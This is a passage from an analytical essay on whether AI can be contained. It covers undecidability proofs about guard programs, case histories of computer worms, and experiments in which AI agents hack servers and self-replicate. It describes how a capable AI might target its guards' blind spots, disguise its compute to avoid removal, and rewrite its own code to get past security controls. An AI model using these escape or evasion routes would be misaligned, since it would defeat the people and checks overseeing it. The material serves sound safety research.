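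This proof has the same structure as Contrary, with infection in place of stopping. Alfonseca and colleagues' proof relies on the same contradiction through Turing's result, although HaltHarm never runs the guard. Either method works for both viruses and harmful programs. Evans, for example, proves Cohen's result with a program that runs an arbitrary program P and then infects a file, so that it acts as a virus only if P finishes. (P might infect something itself, so he redirects its writes to temporary copies and destroys them.) *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) applies Cohen's method to AI agents. For any program meant to predict whether agents are safe, it constructs an agent that runs the predictor on itself and does the opposite of what is predicted.

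The argument works for almost any behaviour. Rice's theorem, from 1953, establishes that no method can decide, for every program, whether it behaves in a given way, unless all programs do or none do. This applies to whether a program will ever print a particular word as well as to whether it will harm people. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) reproduces the standard proof, which again uses a program that runs an arbitrary computation first and shows the behaviour only if the computation finishes.

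### Why the proofs cannot put the line at AGI

Neither proof mentions intelligence. HaltHarm only has to execute two instructions, and Cohen reports that some of his experimental viruses were under 100 bytes.

The proof uses only one ability of a superintelligence, that it can run any program. Ordinary computers can do this too, so if this ability made a system uncontainable, an office computer would also be uncontainable. According to Evans, even the processor in a microwave oven could simulate the world's most powerful supercomputer, given enough time and memory. Alfonseca and colleagues themselves quote Turing's remark that a disciplined man with paper, pencil and rubber is in effect a universal machine.

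Franco and Gershenson find that a language model does a limited amount of computation for each piece of text it produces, but can carry out any computation when connected to an external memory. The impossibility result therefore already applies to today's agents. Any line based on the mathematics would fall between a chatbot and the same chatbot with access to a command line, so even a very stupid agent would be over it.

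Alfonseca and colleagues also use Rice's theorem to argue that people may be unable to tell when superintelligence has arrived. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, objects that the theorem covers what a program computes but not how. Two programs can give the same answers at very different speeds, and he thinks intelligence depends partly on speed, since a ChatGPT that took a year to answer each question would seem less intelligent.

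Fox raises the same objection about containment. He accepts that it is undecidable as Alfonseca and colleagues define it. But on his own definition, a contained program must also not leak dangerous information while it runs, as it would if it wrote a secret into memory and then erased it. He thinks it is still an open question whether containment in that sense is decidable. Fox is right that Rice's theorem does not apply automatically, but this may not help a guard much. A program could run a sealed computation without leaking anything and publish a secret only if the computation finished, which would seem to bring back the original difficulty.

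### What a guard can still do

Yampolskiy, who thinks powerful AI is uncontainable, writes that Alfonseca and colleagues prove their result "but only for arbitrary programs". The proofs rule out a method that is right about every program, but not one that is right about a particular program. For example, Cohen's simplest virus put the number 1234567 in the first line of every program it infected, so a guard could detect it by checking that line.

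Safety can still be undecidable for a single fixed system if its inputs vary. Franco and Gershenson describe an agent that runs whatever program it receives and does something dangerous when that program finishes. No method can determine, for every input, whether it is safe to give this agent. A company that understood its agent thoroughly might therefore have no general way to tell which requests were safe. But it could still identify many that were, and it could choose not to build an agent that runs whatever it is given.

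Antivirus software is useful even though Cohen's proof applies to it. A scanner typically looks for approximate signs of a virus, such as a particular string of bytes, and is sometimes wrong. Evans notes that a detector could catch every virus by flagging every program, or avoid all false alarms by flagging none, and that vendors choose something in between. A scanner that wrongly flags one harmless file in a thousand would raise about 100 false alarms on a computer with 100,000 harmless files, and the computer's owner would probably turn it off. The vendor may do better to miss a few more viruses to reduce false alarms.

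The strange programs in the proofs hardly affect this choice. *An Undetectable Computer Virus* (2009) describes a virus that replaces part of its own code at random. No detector can recognise every copy of it without false alarms, even if the detector's author has a specimen to study. But the false alarms that the proof guarantees are for programs that would have spread if the detector had cleared them, and no user would mind having those flagged.

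In the 2016 version of their paper, Alfonseca and colleagues did not discuss approximate answers. In the 2021 version, they added that a guard could at best have an arbitrarily small error rate, never zero. Even Haider recommends accepting small error rates. How reassuring such rates are depends on how much harm an error would do, since a company can recover from a missed virus but might not from a missed superintelligence.

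If errors would do too much harm, a guard can refuse every program it cannot check. The containment proof does not apply to such a guard, because the proof requires Control to let every harmless program run. Pérez-Acle proves that any set of rules that never admits an unsafe program also shuts out some safe program not much longer than the rules, so adding rules never lets in every safe program. But a hospital needs only its records system, its appointment software and a few other programs. Pérez-Acle therefore suggests a checkable list that contains everything the guard must admit and nothing it must refuse.

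Such caution makes a system less useful. Cohen warned that rules that restrict sharing whenever there is doubt tend to push users towards complete isolation. Babcock and colleagues faced a similar trade-off with heavy containment of an AGI.

A guard can also act while the program is running. Pérez-Acle observes that if a program must never open a certain safe, watching the program will catch every violation. A guard that controls the lock can go further and refuse the request. This makes HaltHarm easy to deal with if the guard can recognise and block the harmful action, because nobody has to predict whether T will finish.

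Evans sees no theoretical reason why software that monitors behaviour could not be perfect, provided someone could define malicious behaviour precisely enough. Cohen was more pessimistic, because viruses use the same services as legitimate programs. A compiler, which turns a programmer's code into a form the computer can run, may legitimately compile a new version of itself, and by his definition this makes it a virus. Which of them is right depends on the rule being enforced. Monitoring software can detect that a program is sending a file over the network, but may be unable to determine whether the file is a report or a disguised copy of the program. Cutting the connection would stop the copy, but it would also block a legitimate report.

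The proofs also concern only the guard's judgment of what a program will do. They give no reason to think people could not stop a harmful program after the guard wrongly let it run.

### Checkable programs and finite machines

Programmers can make a guard's work easier by writing programs that are simple to check. Evans gives the example of a program that never sends the computer back to an earlier line, so it is bound to finish. For safety-critical work such as train scheduling, engineers use formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification. Melo, Máximo and colleagues propose something similar for AI in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024). They accept that no method can decide whether an arbitrary model is aligned, but would build models from operations already proven to be aligned and require every model to stop after a finite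 number of steps.

Alfonseca and colleagues doubt that formal verification could help with superintelligence, because such a machine would use a general-purpose programming language and take the state of the world as its input. The first reason is weak, because a general-purpose language allows uncheckable programs but doesn't require them. A program that counts down from ten is as easy to check in such a language as in any other. The second reason is much stronger. A railway engineer can specify that two trains must never be on the same stretch of track, but nobody has a comparably exact specification of not harming humans.

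The machines in these proofs have unlimited memory, whereas a real computer has a finite number of possible states. A program on a real computer must eventually either halt or repeat a state, and if it repeats a state it will loop for ever. Given enough time, someone could therefore solve the halting problem for any real computer by running the program until it does one or the other. But this could take far too long in practice, because even a computer with 16 kilobytes of memory, Evans's example, has 2¹³¹⁰⁷² possible states, a number with about 39,000 digits. Franco and Gershenson reach a similar conclusion about agents. When memory and running time are limited, safety becomes decidable, but the general problem is still so hard that no practical method is likely to solve every case.

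A short time limit helps more. If the rule is that a program must not open the safe in its first hour, a guard can run it for an hour with an imitation safe and see whether the program opens it. Pérez-Acle proves that any checker that is always right must take nearly this long for at least some programs. The test is conclusive only if the program receives the same input in the test as it will receive outside. The proofs assume that the guard has this input, D, but a guard testing an AI agent cannot have input that doesn't exist yet, such as next week's email.

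### Could a capable AI seek out the hard cases?

Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that people run billions of programs without proof that the programs are safe, and are confident for practical purposes that none will start a nuclear war. They doubt that anyone could assume the same practical safety with a superintelligence, which might be one of the cases that nobody can check.

Pérez-Acle's simulations give this worry some support. He tested 2.2 million random programs, as well as some designed to contradict their checker, and found that the difficulty was "adversarial rather than typical", meaning that it seldom arises by chance but an opponent can create it on purpose. For example, an AI that was asked to write a company's payroll software and wanted to divert some of the money could make the diversion depend on the result of a calculation too long for the guard to complete. The guard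 might have an excellent record with software from human contractors, but that would mean little if none of them had looked for its blind spots. Attackers can also evade a checker with much simpler tricks. Cohen points out that someone who knew a scanner was looking for 1234567 could change the number to 123456.

A guard's good record with ordinary software is weak evidence that it would work against a capable and hostile AI. But the guard can reject a payroll program that contains an enormous unexplained calculation, because payroll doesn't require one. It can also require the AI to supply a proof that the program is safe. Such a proof may be quick to check even if it is very hard to find, so the guard would not need to be as clever as the AI, and a cleverer AI would be better at finding the proof. The AI would also have to know how the guard works to write a program that does the opposite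 of what the guard predicts, as in Cohen's proof.

These defences work better for software with a precise job than for the AI itself. Nobody can ask for a proof that a model with a trillion weights will never harm anyone, because nobody could state exactly what to prove. A guard that required one would have to refuse every advanced model. But these models are hard to predict mainly because their makers do not understand the weights well enough and cannot try every input, not because of the halting problem. A model that could only give one-word answers would always halt, and its makers still could not say in advance what all its answers would be. Research may reduce that ignorance, and none of these theorems rules that out for a particular model.

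Unlike the proofs, the argument about hard cases makes intelligence relevant, because a more capable AI should be better at finding what its guards cannot check. How capable it would have to be to get past them depends on how good the guards are and how much they refuse. A worm needs no intelligence of its own if its author has already found something the guards cannot check.

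## Whether computer viruses and worms are uncontained

Some people who draw the line early point to software that has no intelligence. In February 2009, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) gathered leading researchers at Asilomar, California, to discuss topics including whether people might lose control of intelligent machines. According to The New York Times' *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009), the scientists mentioned worms and viruses that "defy extermination" and so could be said to have reached a "cockroach" stage of machine intelligence.

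The remark is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the wording is the reporter's and the article does not attribute it to a particular scientist. Horvitz and Selman (2009), who chaired the panel, do not repeat it in their interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*. They write that the panel was sceptical overall about a large-scale loss of control. They mention cleverer malicious software only as a future possibility, in which viruses and worms learn about the people they attack.

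A later version of the idea adds evolution. In the World Economic Forum's *AI weeds*, the former diplomat Joelle Jenny describes a scenario she wrote for the Forum's 2018 risk report. Companies build simple programs to clean up computer systems and, for good commercial reasons, let them hide from antivirus software, copy themselves and modify their own code. The copies vary, the hardiest spread, and they gradually clog the internet, though nobody intended any harm. Jenny doesn't expect such weeds to end the world, but she doubts that people could get rid of them.

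Real worms have a history of nearly 40 years, which is long enough to show what stops them and what doesn't.

### The Morris worm

On 2 November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm onto the internet, which then connected roughly 60,000 computers. It got in through flaws in common Unix programs and by guessing passwords. Morris wanted each copy to check whether a machine already had the worm. But an administrator could have kept it out by faking the answer, so he made the worm install itself one time in seven even if the answer was yes. This was far too often, and copies piled up on the same machines until the machines could do little else.

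The usual figure of 6,000 infected machines is a rough guess. Morris had no way to call the worm back, and a friend's anonymous message explaining how to stop it reached few people in time, partly because the worm had clogged the network. Programmers at several universities analyzed the worm and published fixes within about two days. Administrators soon ended the outbreak by disconnecting their machines, restarting them and installing the fixes. The internet was then small enough that skilled people who often knew each other could look after most of it, which has not been true during any later outbreak.

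### When a spread dies out

People cleaned machines of the Morris worm faster than it infected new ones, and a simple model shows when that is enough to stop a worm. Suppose each infected machine infects *b* others a day while nearly all the machines it reaches are clean and vulnerable, and people clean a fraction *c* of the infected machines each day. A machine then stays infected for 1/*c* days on average and infects *b*/*c* others in that time. The worm spreads if *b*/*c*, called the reproduction number, is above one and dies out if it is below one.

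As the worm spreads, it wastes more of its attempts on machines that already have it. If *x* is the infected share of all vulnerable machines, and a cleaned machine can catch the worm again, the share changes each day by

*bx*(1 − *x*) − *cx*.

With *b* = 0.2 and *c* = 0.1, the reproduction number is 2. The infected share grows until new infections and cleaning balance, at *x* = 1 − *c*/*b* = 0.5. Half the machines stay infected as long as the rates stay the same, even though people clean a tenth of the infected ones every day.

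If better tools raise *c* to 0.25, the reproduction number falls to 0.8. While infected machines are a small share of the total, their number shrinks at a rate of *c* − *b* = 0.05, or about 5% a day, so it halves about every 14 days (ln 2 / 0.05 ≈ 13.9). Starting from a million infected machines, the number falls below one after about 276 days (ln 1,000,000 / 0.05 ≈ 276). The infection can die out without anyone finding every copy at once.

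Repairing the flaw, unlike cleaning, lowers *b*. If 60% of machines have the repair, only 40% of the worm's attempts can succeed. In the original example, this reduces *b* from 0.2 to 0.08 and the reproduction number from 2 to 0.8, even if nobody cleans machines any faster.

The reproduction number determines whether a worm dies out but not how long this takes. With *b* = 0.02 and *c* = 0.025 the number is again 0.8, but everything happens ten times more slowly, and a million infections take about seven and a half years to disappear. A worm can therefore be dying out and still look permanent after a year or two.

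The rates in these examples are invented, and real rates change. In *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015) tried models like these on six years of data from a real worm and decided against them. They argue that constant rates may be realistic for a few weeks but not for six years. The models still help show why a worm can decline without vanishing.

### Conficker

Asghari and colleagues studied Conficker, a worm that appeared in November 2008. It spread through a flaw in Windows that Microsoft had just patched, and in January 2009 a third of machines still lacked the patch. A second version also spread on USB drives and through shared folders with weak passwords. Conficker turned off Windows updates and popular antivirus products and blocked security websites, which made it harder for owners to remove.

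Each day the infected machines looked for instructions at 250 web addresses, which the worm generated by a formula. The authors needed to register only one of these to reach the machines, while defenders had to block all 250. Microsoft, antivirus companies, academics and the organisations that manage web addresses formed the Conficker Working Group to block them. The group made small errors twice in March 2009, and the authors got through to some of the machines. They installed a version that generated 50,000 addresses a day and could pass updates directly from one infected machine to another. In April they used it to sell fake antivirus software to nearly a million people. But most of the machines were already out of their reach, and they eventually abandoned the rest. In 2011 police in several countries arrested people connected with the fraud.

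None of this cleaned the infected machines, which kept contacting the same addresses. The defenders now owned those addresses and could log the connections, and Asghari and colleagues used the logs to measure how fast the worm declined in 62 countries. Infections peaked around the end of 2010, apparently because Conficker had run out of vulnerable machines. They then fell at a fairly steady rate, which was 37% a year in the median country, about 23% in the slowest countries and more than 50% in the fastest. After six years, nearly a million machines were still infected. If the median rate continued, a million infections would take about 30 years to fall below one.

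Many people could have acted against Conficker, but few had much reason to. Microsoft distributed its removal tool through automatic updates, which Conficker turned off. The Honeynet Project, a group of security researchers, made a program that removed the worm from running machines. It also made a "vaccine", because some cleaned machines had been infected again. Several countries set up national centres that told internet providers which of their customers were infected. Asghari and colleagues found no sign that these countries cleaned up faster than others. They compared only a handful of countries with centres, so they could have missed a modest benefit, but they would probably have seen a large one.

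They suggest that some providers may have seen no point in paying to remove a worm that no longer received commands from anyone. Two North American providers told them that some customers ignored repeated warnings and that others were reinfected soon after cleaning. In many countries, Conficker declined more slowly than the use of Windows XP and Vista, the main systems it could infect. Much of the apparent cleanup may therefore have been people throwing out old computers.

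Countries with a lot of pirated software had much higher infection peaks, probably because people with pirated copies of Windows often turn off automatic updates. Asghari and colleagues conclude that automatic updates and automatic removal are among the best defences. Finland, which had been notifying owners and helping them clean up since 2005, had consistently low infection rates. This suggests that Conficker lasted because so many people neglected their computers. Cohen's proof that no detector can recognise every virus does little to explain why it lasted, since existing tools could detect and remove Conficker.

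### WannaCry and NotPetya

Two worms in 2017, WannaCry and NotPetya, did far more damage in far less time. In April of that year, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published attack tools that the US National Security Agency had developed. Within two months, other people had built them into both worms. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) estimates that WannaCry did about $1 billion of damage and NotPetya about $10 billion.

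Before encrypting a machine's files and demanding a ransom, WannaCry tried to contact an unregistered web address, and it stopped if it got an answer. Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, registered the address to study the worm and found that he had switched it off. Halstead and Righetti call this an accidental kill switch and write that it halted the attack after seven hours. Registering the address did not unlock anyone's files or remove copies of the worm from infected machines. It also protected only machines that could reach the address, and someone could have released a new version without the check. The lasting remedy was a patch that Microsoft had published in March, before the attack, but machine owners had to install it.

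NotPetya had no such switch. Its creators designed it to confine the damage to Ukraine, but it reached international companies and spread through their networks. It left most of the machines it infected unusable, so they soon stopped spreading it. Administrators disconnected whatever still worked and rebuilt the rest from backups. The outbreak was brief, but the companies bore the cost of lost data and business.

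How long a worm persists and how much damage it does are different things. Conficker stayed on machines for many years and did comparatively little with them, while WannaCry did most of its harm in a working day. Even a worm that eventually dies out can destroy a company's records within hours. Halstead and Righetti estimate that, with modest changes to the code, worst-case versions of these two worms could have caused damage on the order of $100 billion. The damage was limited largely because of an oversight by one worm's creators and a choice by the other's, so these cases are weaker evidence of defenders' ability to contain worms than the short outbreaks suggest.

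The longer record is more encouraging. Halstead and Righetti report that between 1998 and 2005 individual hackers regularly released worms that infected from thousands to tens of millions of systems. Better security has since made this much harder, and states have carried out the recent major attacks.

### PlugX

PlugX comes closest to being a virus that no one can stop. It is a program for controlling other people's computers, and Chinese espionage groups have used it since 2008. According to the US Justice Department, the Chinese government paid a group known as Mustang Panda to develop the version that became a worm. This version, from 2020, copies itself to USB flash drives, probably so that it can reach computers with no internet connection. It hides the drive's contents behind a shortcut with the drive's name. A user who clicks on the shortcut sees the usual files while the worm installs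 itself unnoticed. It then checks every 30 seconds for another drive to infect, according to SecurityWeek.

The PlugX worm spread so widely that its operators probably could no longer manage it, and they abandoned the server that sent it commands. In September 2023, Félix Aimé and Charles Meslay of Sekoia, a French security company, took over the server's internet address for $7. They told The Record that they had expected a few thousand victims. *Unplugging PlugX* (Aimé and Meslay, 2024) reports that between 90,000 and 100,000 internet addresses contacted the server each day, and that more than 2.5 million did over six months, from over 170 countries.

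The larger figure probably exaggerates the number of machines. Many internet providers periodically give customers a new address, and Asghari and colleagues note that in Germany this typically happens every day. A single computer could therefore appear in Sekoia's records more than a hundred times in six months. The same problem may affect SecurityWeek's statement that the worm was still infecting about 20,000 machines a day. If that many new machines had been infected every day, the daily total should have climbed quickly unless people were cleaning machines just as fast.

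The operators had built in a command that makes PlugX delete itself. Whoever holds the server's address can send it, and the same short reply works on every computer. But it leaves flash drives infected, and a drive that has been in a drawer for two years can start the infection again. Aimé and Meslay also wrote a more elaborate set of replies that cleans any drive plugged in at the time. This means moving and deleting files on a stranger's drive, and it still misses unplugged drives and computers that are never online. The researchers call the worm "nearly unstoppable" because of the way it spreads.

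Sekoia did not want to delete software from computers in 170 countries on its own authority, so it left the decision to national governments. Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal* reports that 34 countries asked for the records and 22 were interested in removal, but only ten went through with it. The campaign sent 59,475 replies to 5,539 addresses. In the United States, the FBI obtained nine warrants between August 2024 and January 2025 and, according to the Justice Department, deleted the worm from about 4,258 computers and networks. Gizmodo reports that at least 45,000 American addresses had contacted the server since September 2023. Even if some computers had several addresses, the FBI probably missed many infected machines.

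PlugX could still be controlled after it had supposedly escaped everyone's control. With an address that cost $7, two researchers could have ordered it to remove itself from most of the connected computers it was on, had the law allowed it. Aimé and Meslay warn that anyone else who acquired such an address could give the machines new and harmful orders, so a worm may still be dangerous after its owners lose control of it.

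### Persistent but beatable

Conficker and PlugX are uncontained in the sense used here, because copies remained on machines and drives that no person or organisation had the power to clean. The Morris worm was uncontained for a few days at most. WannaCry is harder to classify, because a copy can survive for years on an old machine without doing anything.

People could have done more to contain Conficker and WannaCry. Repairs for the flaws these worms used were available before either spread widely, so prompt updating would have kept both off many machines. Even after Conficker had spread, governments could have made providers disconnect infected customers until they cleaned their computers. Nobody thought the worm was worth that much trouble, and the student's copying program would not have been worth it either. PlugX is a stronger case for the early line, because no government could search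 170 countries for flash drives at a reasonable cost.

None of these worms was uncontrollable in von Wendt's sense. Conficker resisted removal by blocking updates and security websites, but it used the same few methods on every machine. When defenders took over its addresses, the worm could not respond until the people who wrote it released a new version. Once they gave up, Conficker stopped changing. Each time someone repaired or replaced a vulnerable computer, the worm had one fewer machine it could infect, and it could not find a way to infect other kinds. Defenders could therefore outlast it even though they were often slow and badly organised.

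The comparison with cockroaches also fails here. Cockroaches evolve resistance to the poisons people use on them, but these worms changed only when people rewrote them. A copy of Conficker on a forgotten office computer is the same program it was in 2009. Jenny's weeds would be more like cockroaches, because their copies vary and the fittest spread.

### How far the likeness to AI goes

People often cite this history to argue that nobody could turn off an AI that had escaped. The comparison is a good one in some respects:

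- Copies: deleting a model's weights from one machine, like deleting a worm, does nothing to a copy on another. A stored copy may also lie unused for years, as PlugX does on a flash drive, until someone runs it.
- No single off switch: once copies are on machines with many different owners, no one person can stop them all. WannaCry and PlugX were exceptions because their authors had left in a way to stop them, and an escaped AI might have no equivalent.
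- Slow cleanup: removal depends on owners who may not know about the problem or care, and on governments that must each give permission. These obstacles would be much the same for an AI as for a worm.

In other respects an AI is quite different:

- File size: a worm of 100 kilobytes crosses a 100-megabit connection in about a hundredth of a second. A model of one terabyte takes about 22 hours, which gives people far more time to notice. Smaller models travel faster but can do less.
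- Hardware: Conficker could run on almost any unrepaired Windows computer, including one that its owner had forgotten, whereas a leading AI model needs GPU servers, which are far fewer and which their owners watch more closely.
- Goals: a worm follows its instructions whether or not they help it survive. An AI protecting itself for the sake of a goal might even try to seem harmless, so that people had as little reason to remove it as they had with Conficker.
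- Adaptation: a worm keeps its authors' methods until they supply new ones, whereas a capable AI might find its own.

An escaped AI's large file size and hardware needs make it easier to contain than a worm, while its ability to adapt makes it harder. These differences don't favour either side overall, and some matter more than others. A lack of hardware can keep the AI's reproduction number below one, but perhaps only until the AI finds a way around the shortage.

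In the model of infection and cleaning, suppose an AI copies itself to GPU servers at a rate of *b* = 0.2 per day, and the owners take four days on average to notice and remove it, so that *c* = 0.25. The reproduction number is 0.8, and the AI dies out as a worm would. If the AI learns to disguise its work as an ordinary computing job, and the owners now take ten days, *c* falls to 0.1 and the reproduction number rises to 2. The AI then spreads, even though the defenders have done nothing wrong. They can respond by improving their monitoring, but the result depends on which side adapts faster, whereas they could simply wait for an abandoned worm to die out.

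The Conficker Working Group faced a small version of such a contest in early 2009, when the worm's creators responded to its blockade by raising the number of addresses from 250 to 50,000 a day. The defenders mostly succeeded, but they had to coordinate across the world, and two mistakes let the creators back in. The creators needed weeks to write each new version, while an AI that could write its own might need much less time. It could also help people who wanted to release ordinary worms.

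Halstead and Righetti studied that second danger. They found broad agreement that the hardest part of making a worm like WannaCry is developing an attack that works on widely used software without anyone clicking on anything. In 2025 they asked a small group of security experts and forecasters to suppose that AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop such an attack in three months. On that assumption, the median estimate of the chance of a worm doing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 roughly tripled. Only 17 to 21 people answered each round, so the estimates are rough. Halstead and Righetti add that AI models became much better at developing attacks in 2026, after the survey. Each of the resulting worms might still have fixed methods and eventually die out, but defenders would have to deal with many more of them.

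## Whether present AI models can spread beyond recall

An AI model, like a computer worm, could end up where nobody can remove it, either because people copy it or because an AI agent does.

### Copies that people make

People have already put many models beyond recall by publishing their weights. Published weights are in one respect harder to remove than the Conficker worm was, because people want to keep them. Hardly anyone wanted Conficker, and the difficulty was getting the owners of infected computers to remove it. Many people would refuse to delete a model they find useful, and some would probably make extra copies as soon as a government asked them to delete it.

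Corrections don't reach the old copies either. If a company finds its model is too willing to help with break-ins, it can publish a more cautious version, but anyone who prefers the old one can keep using it.

A published model is therefore uncontained, but it is not uncontrollable, because whoever runs a copy can stop it. A government that tried to end its use might face many users who refused to stop, but the model itself would not resist.

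But if a user connects the model to tools and tells it to spread, stopping it may mean stopping copies that she did not make and cannot find.

### Copies that agents make

An agent must complete several steps in sequence to copy itself, and researchers began by testing those steps separately. In 2025 Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues built RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks, for the UK government's AI Security Institute. The tasks cover obtaining money, computing power and a model's weights, setting up a copy on another machine, and keeping it running for a long time. The team tested five leading models and concluded that none posed a credible threat of self-replication, though the models could do many of the steps and were improving rapidly.

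Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, scored above 50% in 15 of the 20 groups of tasks. A task counted as done if any of ten tries succeeded, so even a model with a 7% chance on each independent try would score about 52% (1 − 0.93¹⁰ ≈ 0.52). An escaped agent might not get ten tries at deceiving a hosting company.

In the same year, Pan and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai had models do the copying from beginning to end. According to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, a model with 32 billion weights set up a working copy of itself in 70% of attempts. But the researchers had given it access to the second machine, so it only had to install software there.

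Palisade Research tested whether an AI agent could also break into the machine where it was to install the copy. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, published in May 2026, describes more than 1,000 runs. In the basic test, the agent ran on one machine, and a second ran a web application with one easily exploited flaw. The prompt told the agent to break into the second machine and install a working model there, along with its supporting software. A run succeeded if the new copy answered a request.

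| Model (release date, where given) | Weights it installed | Working copies | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 2 of 36 runs | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 6 of 37 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 29 of 36 | 81% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 0 of 47 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 0 of 85 | 0% |
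| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 12 of 36 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Its own | 9 of 47 | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Its own | 0 of 25 | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Its own | 4 of 31 | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 16 of 48 | 33% |

The Qwen models are open-weight, and the last number in each name is roughly how many billions of weights the model has. The table leaves out runs where the model refused the task.

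In the 81% of runs where Opus 4.6 succeeded, it installed Qwen3.5-122B rather than itself, because Anthropic does not publish Opus 4.6's weights. Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in only 19% of its own runs, so a weaker model would carry out every break-in after the first. The copies could instead send their requests to Opus 4.6 over the internet, but then Anthropic could cut them off.

Qwen3.6-27B's 33% success rate matters more because the model copied itself, it runs on a single data-centre GPU, and anyone can download it. With only 48 runs, its true success rate on this test could be anywhere from about 22% to 47%.

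The results also roughly show how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones at this task. By May 2026 the best open-weight model in the test had passed Opus 4.5, from November 2025, but not Opus 4.6, from February. It was therefore between three and six months behind Anthropic's models, and it had caught up with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, from March. The lag may be quite different at other tasks, and companies have since released stronger models of both kinds.

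Palisade then tested whether a copy could make another copy. The researchers rented four servers, in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, and started Qwen3.6-27B on the first with a single prompt. It broke into the second server and started a copy there. That copy did the same to the third server, and the next copy to the fourth. Each break-in used a different kind of flaw. All three copies were running after 2 hours 41 minutes without human help, and the researchers then ended the experiment.

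This is good evidence that copies can make further copies, but the researchers had set up favourable conditions. Every server had a suitable GPU, the web applications had no defences, and each copy could reach the next server using a name given in the prompt. The applications also stored login details where an intruder could find them, which Palisade acknowledges is rare in real applications. In a separate series with the larger Qwen3.5-122B, the success rate was 19% for the first copy, 9% for the second and 6% for the third. The targets differed at each stage, so the decline doesn't prove that later copies were less able.

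In some runs the agent worked out, without any suggestion from people, that the model was publicly available. It then downloaded the model from Hugging Face, a website where developers publish models, instead of copying the weights from the first machine. An agent running a closed model must get a huge file past the company's security before it can copy itself, but this step is unnecessary for an open-weight model because people have already published the weights.

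### An AI worm on an office network

In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) tested an AI worm on an imitation of a company's network, isolated from the internet. The network had 33 virtual machines, including servers, workstations and small connected devices. Each had at least one known weakness, such as an unrepaired flaw or a default password. The worm used an open-weight model from 2025 that fits on one GPU. It started on a single machine with no information about the others and ran for seven days without human help. The researchers repeated this 15 times.

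On average, the worm found 31.3 weaknesses, gained administrator access to 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4 of the network's 33 machines, or 62%. Guan and colleagues also write that it exploited 73.8% of the network. This appears to be a mistake, because 23.1 is 73.8% of the 31.3 weaknesses found but 70% of the 33 machines.

The worm did this with a fairly unreliable model. Only 44% of its attempts to take over a machine succeeded, and most of the failures came from badly written attack code rather than a poor choice of attack. But the worm soon had many copies, and when one failed against a machine, another could try something else. The copies shared stolen passwords and avoided attacking the same machine at the same time.

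The worm could also use weaknesses discovered after its model was trained, whereas Conficker's creators would have had to write a new version to exploit a new flaw. The researchers set up three further machines with flaws disclosed in April and May 2026, and gave the worm access to public information about those flaws. It gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts.

In The Standard's *Why AI makes computer worms harder to stop*, Nicolas Papernot, one of the researchers, says that patching a fixed set of flaws used to be enough to protect a machine from a worm, whereas defenders now have to anticipate any weakness the machine might have, including a reused password. He is right that this is much harder, but the prototype did not discover any previously unknown flaws. A fully patched machine with no careless settings would probably have kept it out, so the prototype's success depended largely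 on the same neglect that let Conficker keep spreading.

Several features of the experiment limit what it says about a real network:

- The model stayed where it was. To save hardware, a shared pool of GPUs answered the requests of all the copies in the main runs, so the worm was copying its software and not the weights. In a separate test it set up the model as well, and this worked in 22 of 32 attempts (68.8%).
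- People had written the hardest part. The model kept making errors when it installed itself, so the researchers gave it ready-made tools for the job. With these it copied itself to 88% of the machines it had taken over.
- Nobody fought back. The machines had no antivirus software and no active defences. Every machine could also reach every other, which Guan and colleagues call a worst case. They expect that even a basic division of the network into separate parts would have limited the worm substantially.
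- It was slow. The worm took about five days to reach half the network, because each target required hundreds of requests to the model. WannaCry's main outbreak was over in seven hours.

In one respect the test understates the risk, because the researchers deliberately gave the worm no means of hiding, and a criminal would add one.

Several times the worm rewrote its own code after a failure, sometimes to get around a machine's security controls. Guan and colleagues had expected not to be able to rely on anything inside the virtual machines, so they enforced containment from the software that ran those machines, which the worm could not reach. They also inspected the machines directly instead of trusting the worm's own records. The containment held. The rewriting is a small sign of the adaptability that Conficker lacked, although the worm was adapting to fixed obstacles, not to people changing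 their defences in response.

### Enough machines to keep going

To keep spreading, an AI model, like a computer worm, must make an average of at least one new copy per existing copy before someone removes it. If each attempt has a 33% chance of success, a new copy takes about three attempts on average. At 6%, the rate for the third copy in Palisade's series, it takes about 17.

Time alone would not be much of an obstacle. Palisade found that each copy took 30 to 60 minutes to make, and it cites a 2024 estimate that companies typically take ten days to notice an intruder. If every attempt took an hour, a copy could make 240 attempts in ten days. Even if only 6% of them succeeded, it would produce about 14 more copies.

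But the model would need a steady supply of machines to attack, and this is probably the real limit. Suppose that one in 1,000 of the machines it can reach has a suitable GPU, and that one in 20 of those has a flaw it can use. It must then check about 20,000 machines to find one target. If it tries each target once, with a 33% chance of success, it must check about 60,000 to make one copy. Five independent attempts per target would raise that chance to about 86% (1 − 0.67⁵ ≈ 0.86) and reduce the number to about 23,000, but more attempts could not reduce it below 20,000.

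These proportions are invented, and nobody has tested an agent's ability to find such machines across the internet. Palisade thinks the main bottleneck is likely to be finding GPU servers that are both reachable and vulnerable. It adds that capable models are getting smaller and GPUs more common, so this bottleneck is easing.

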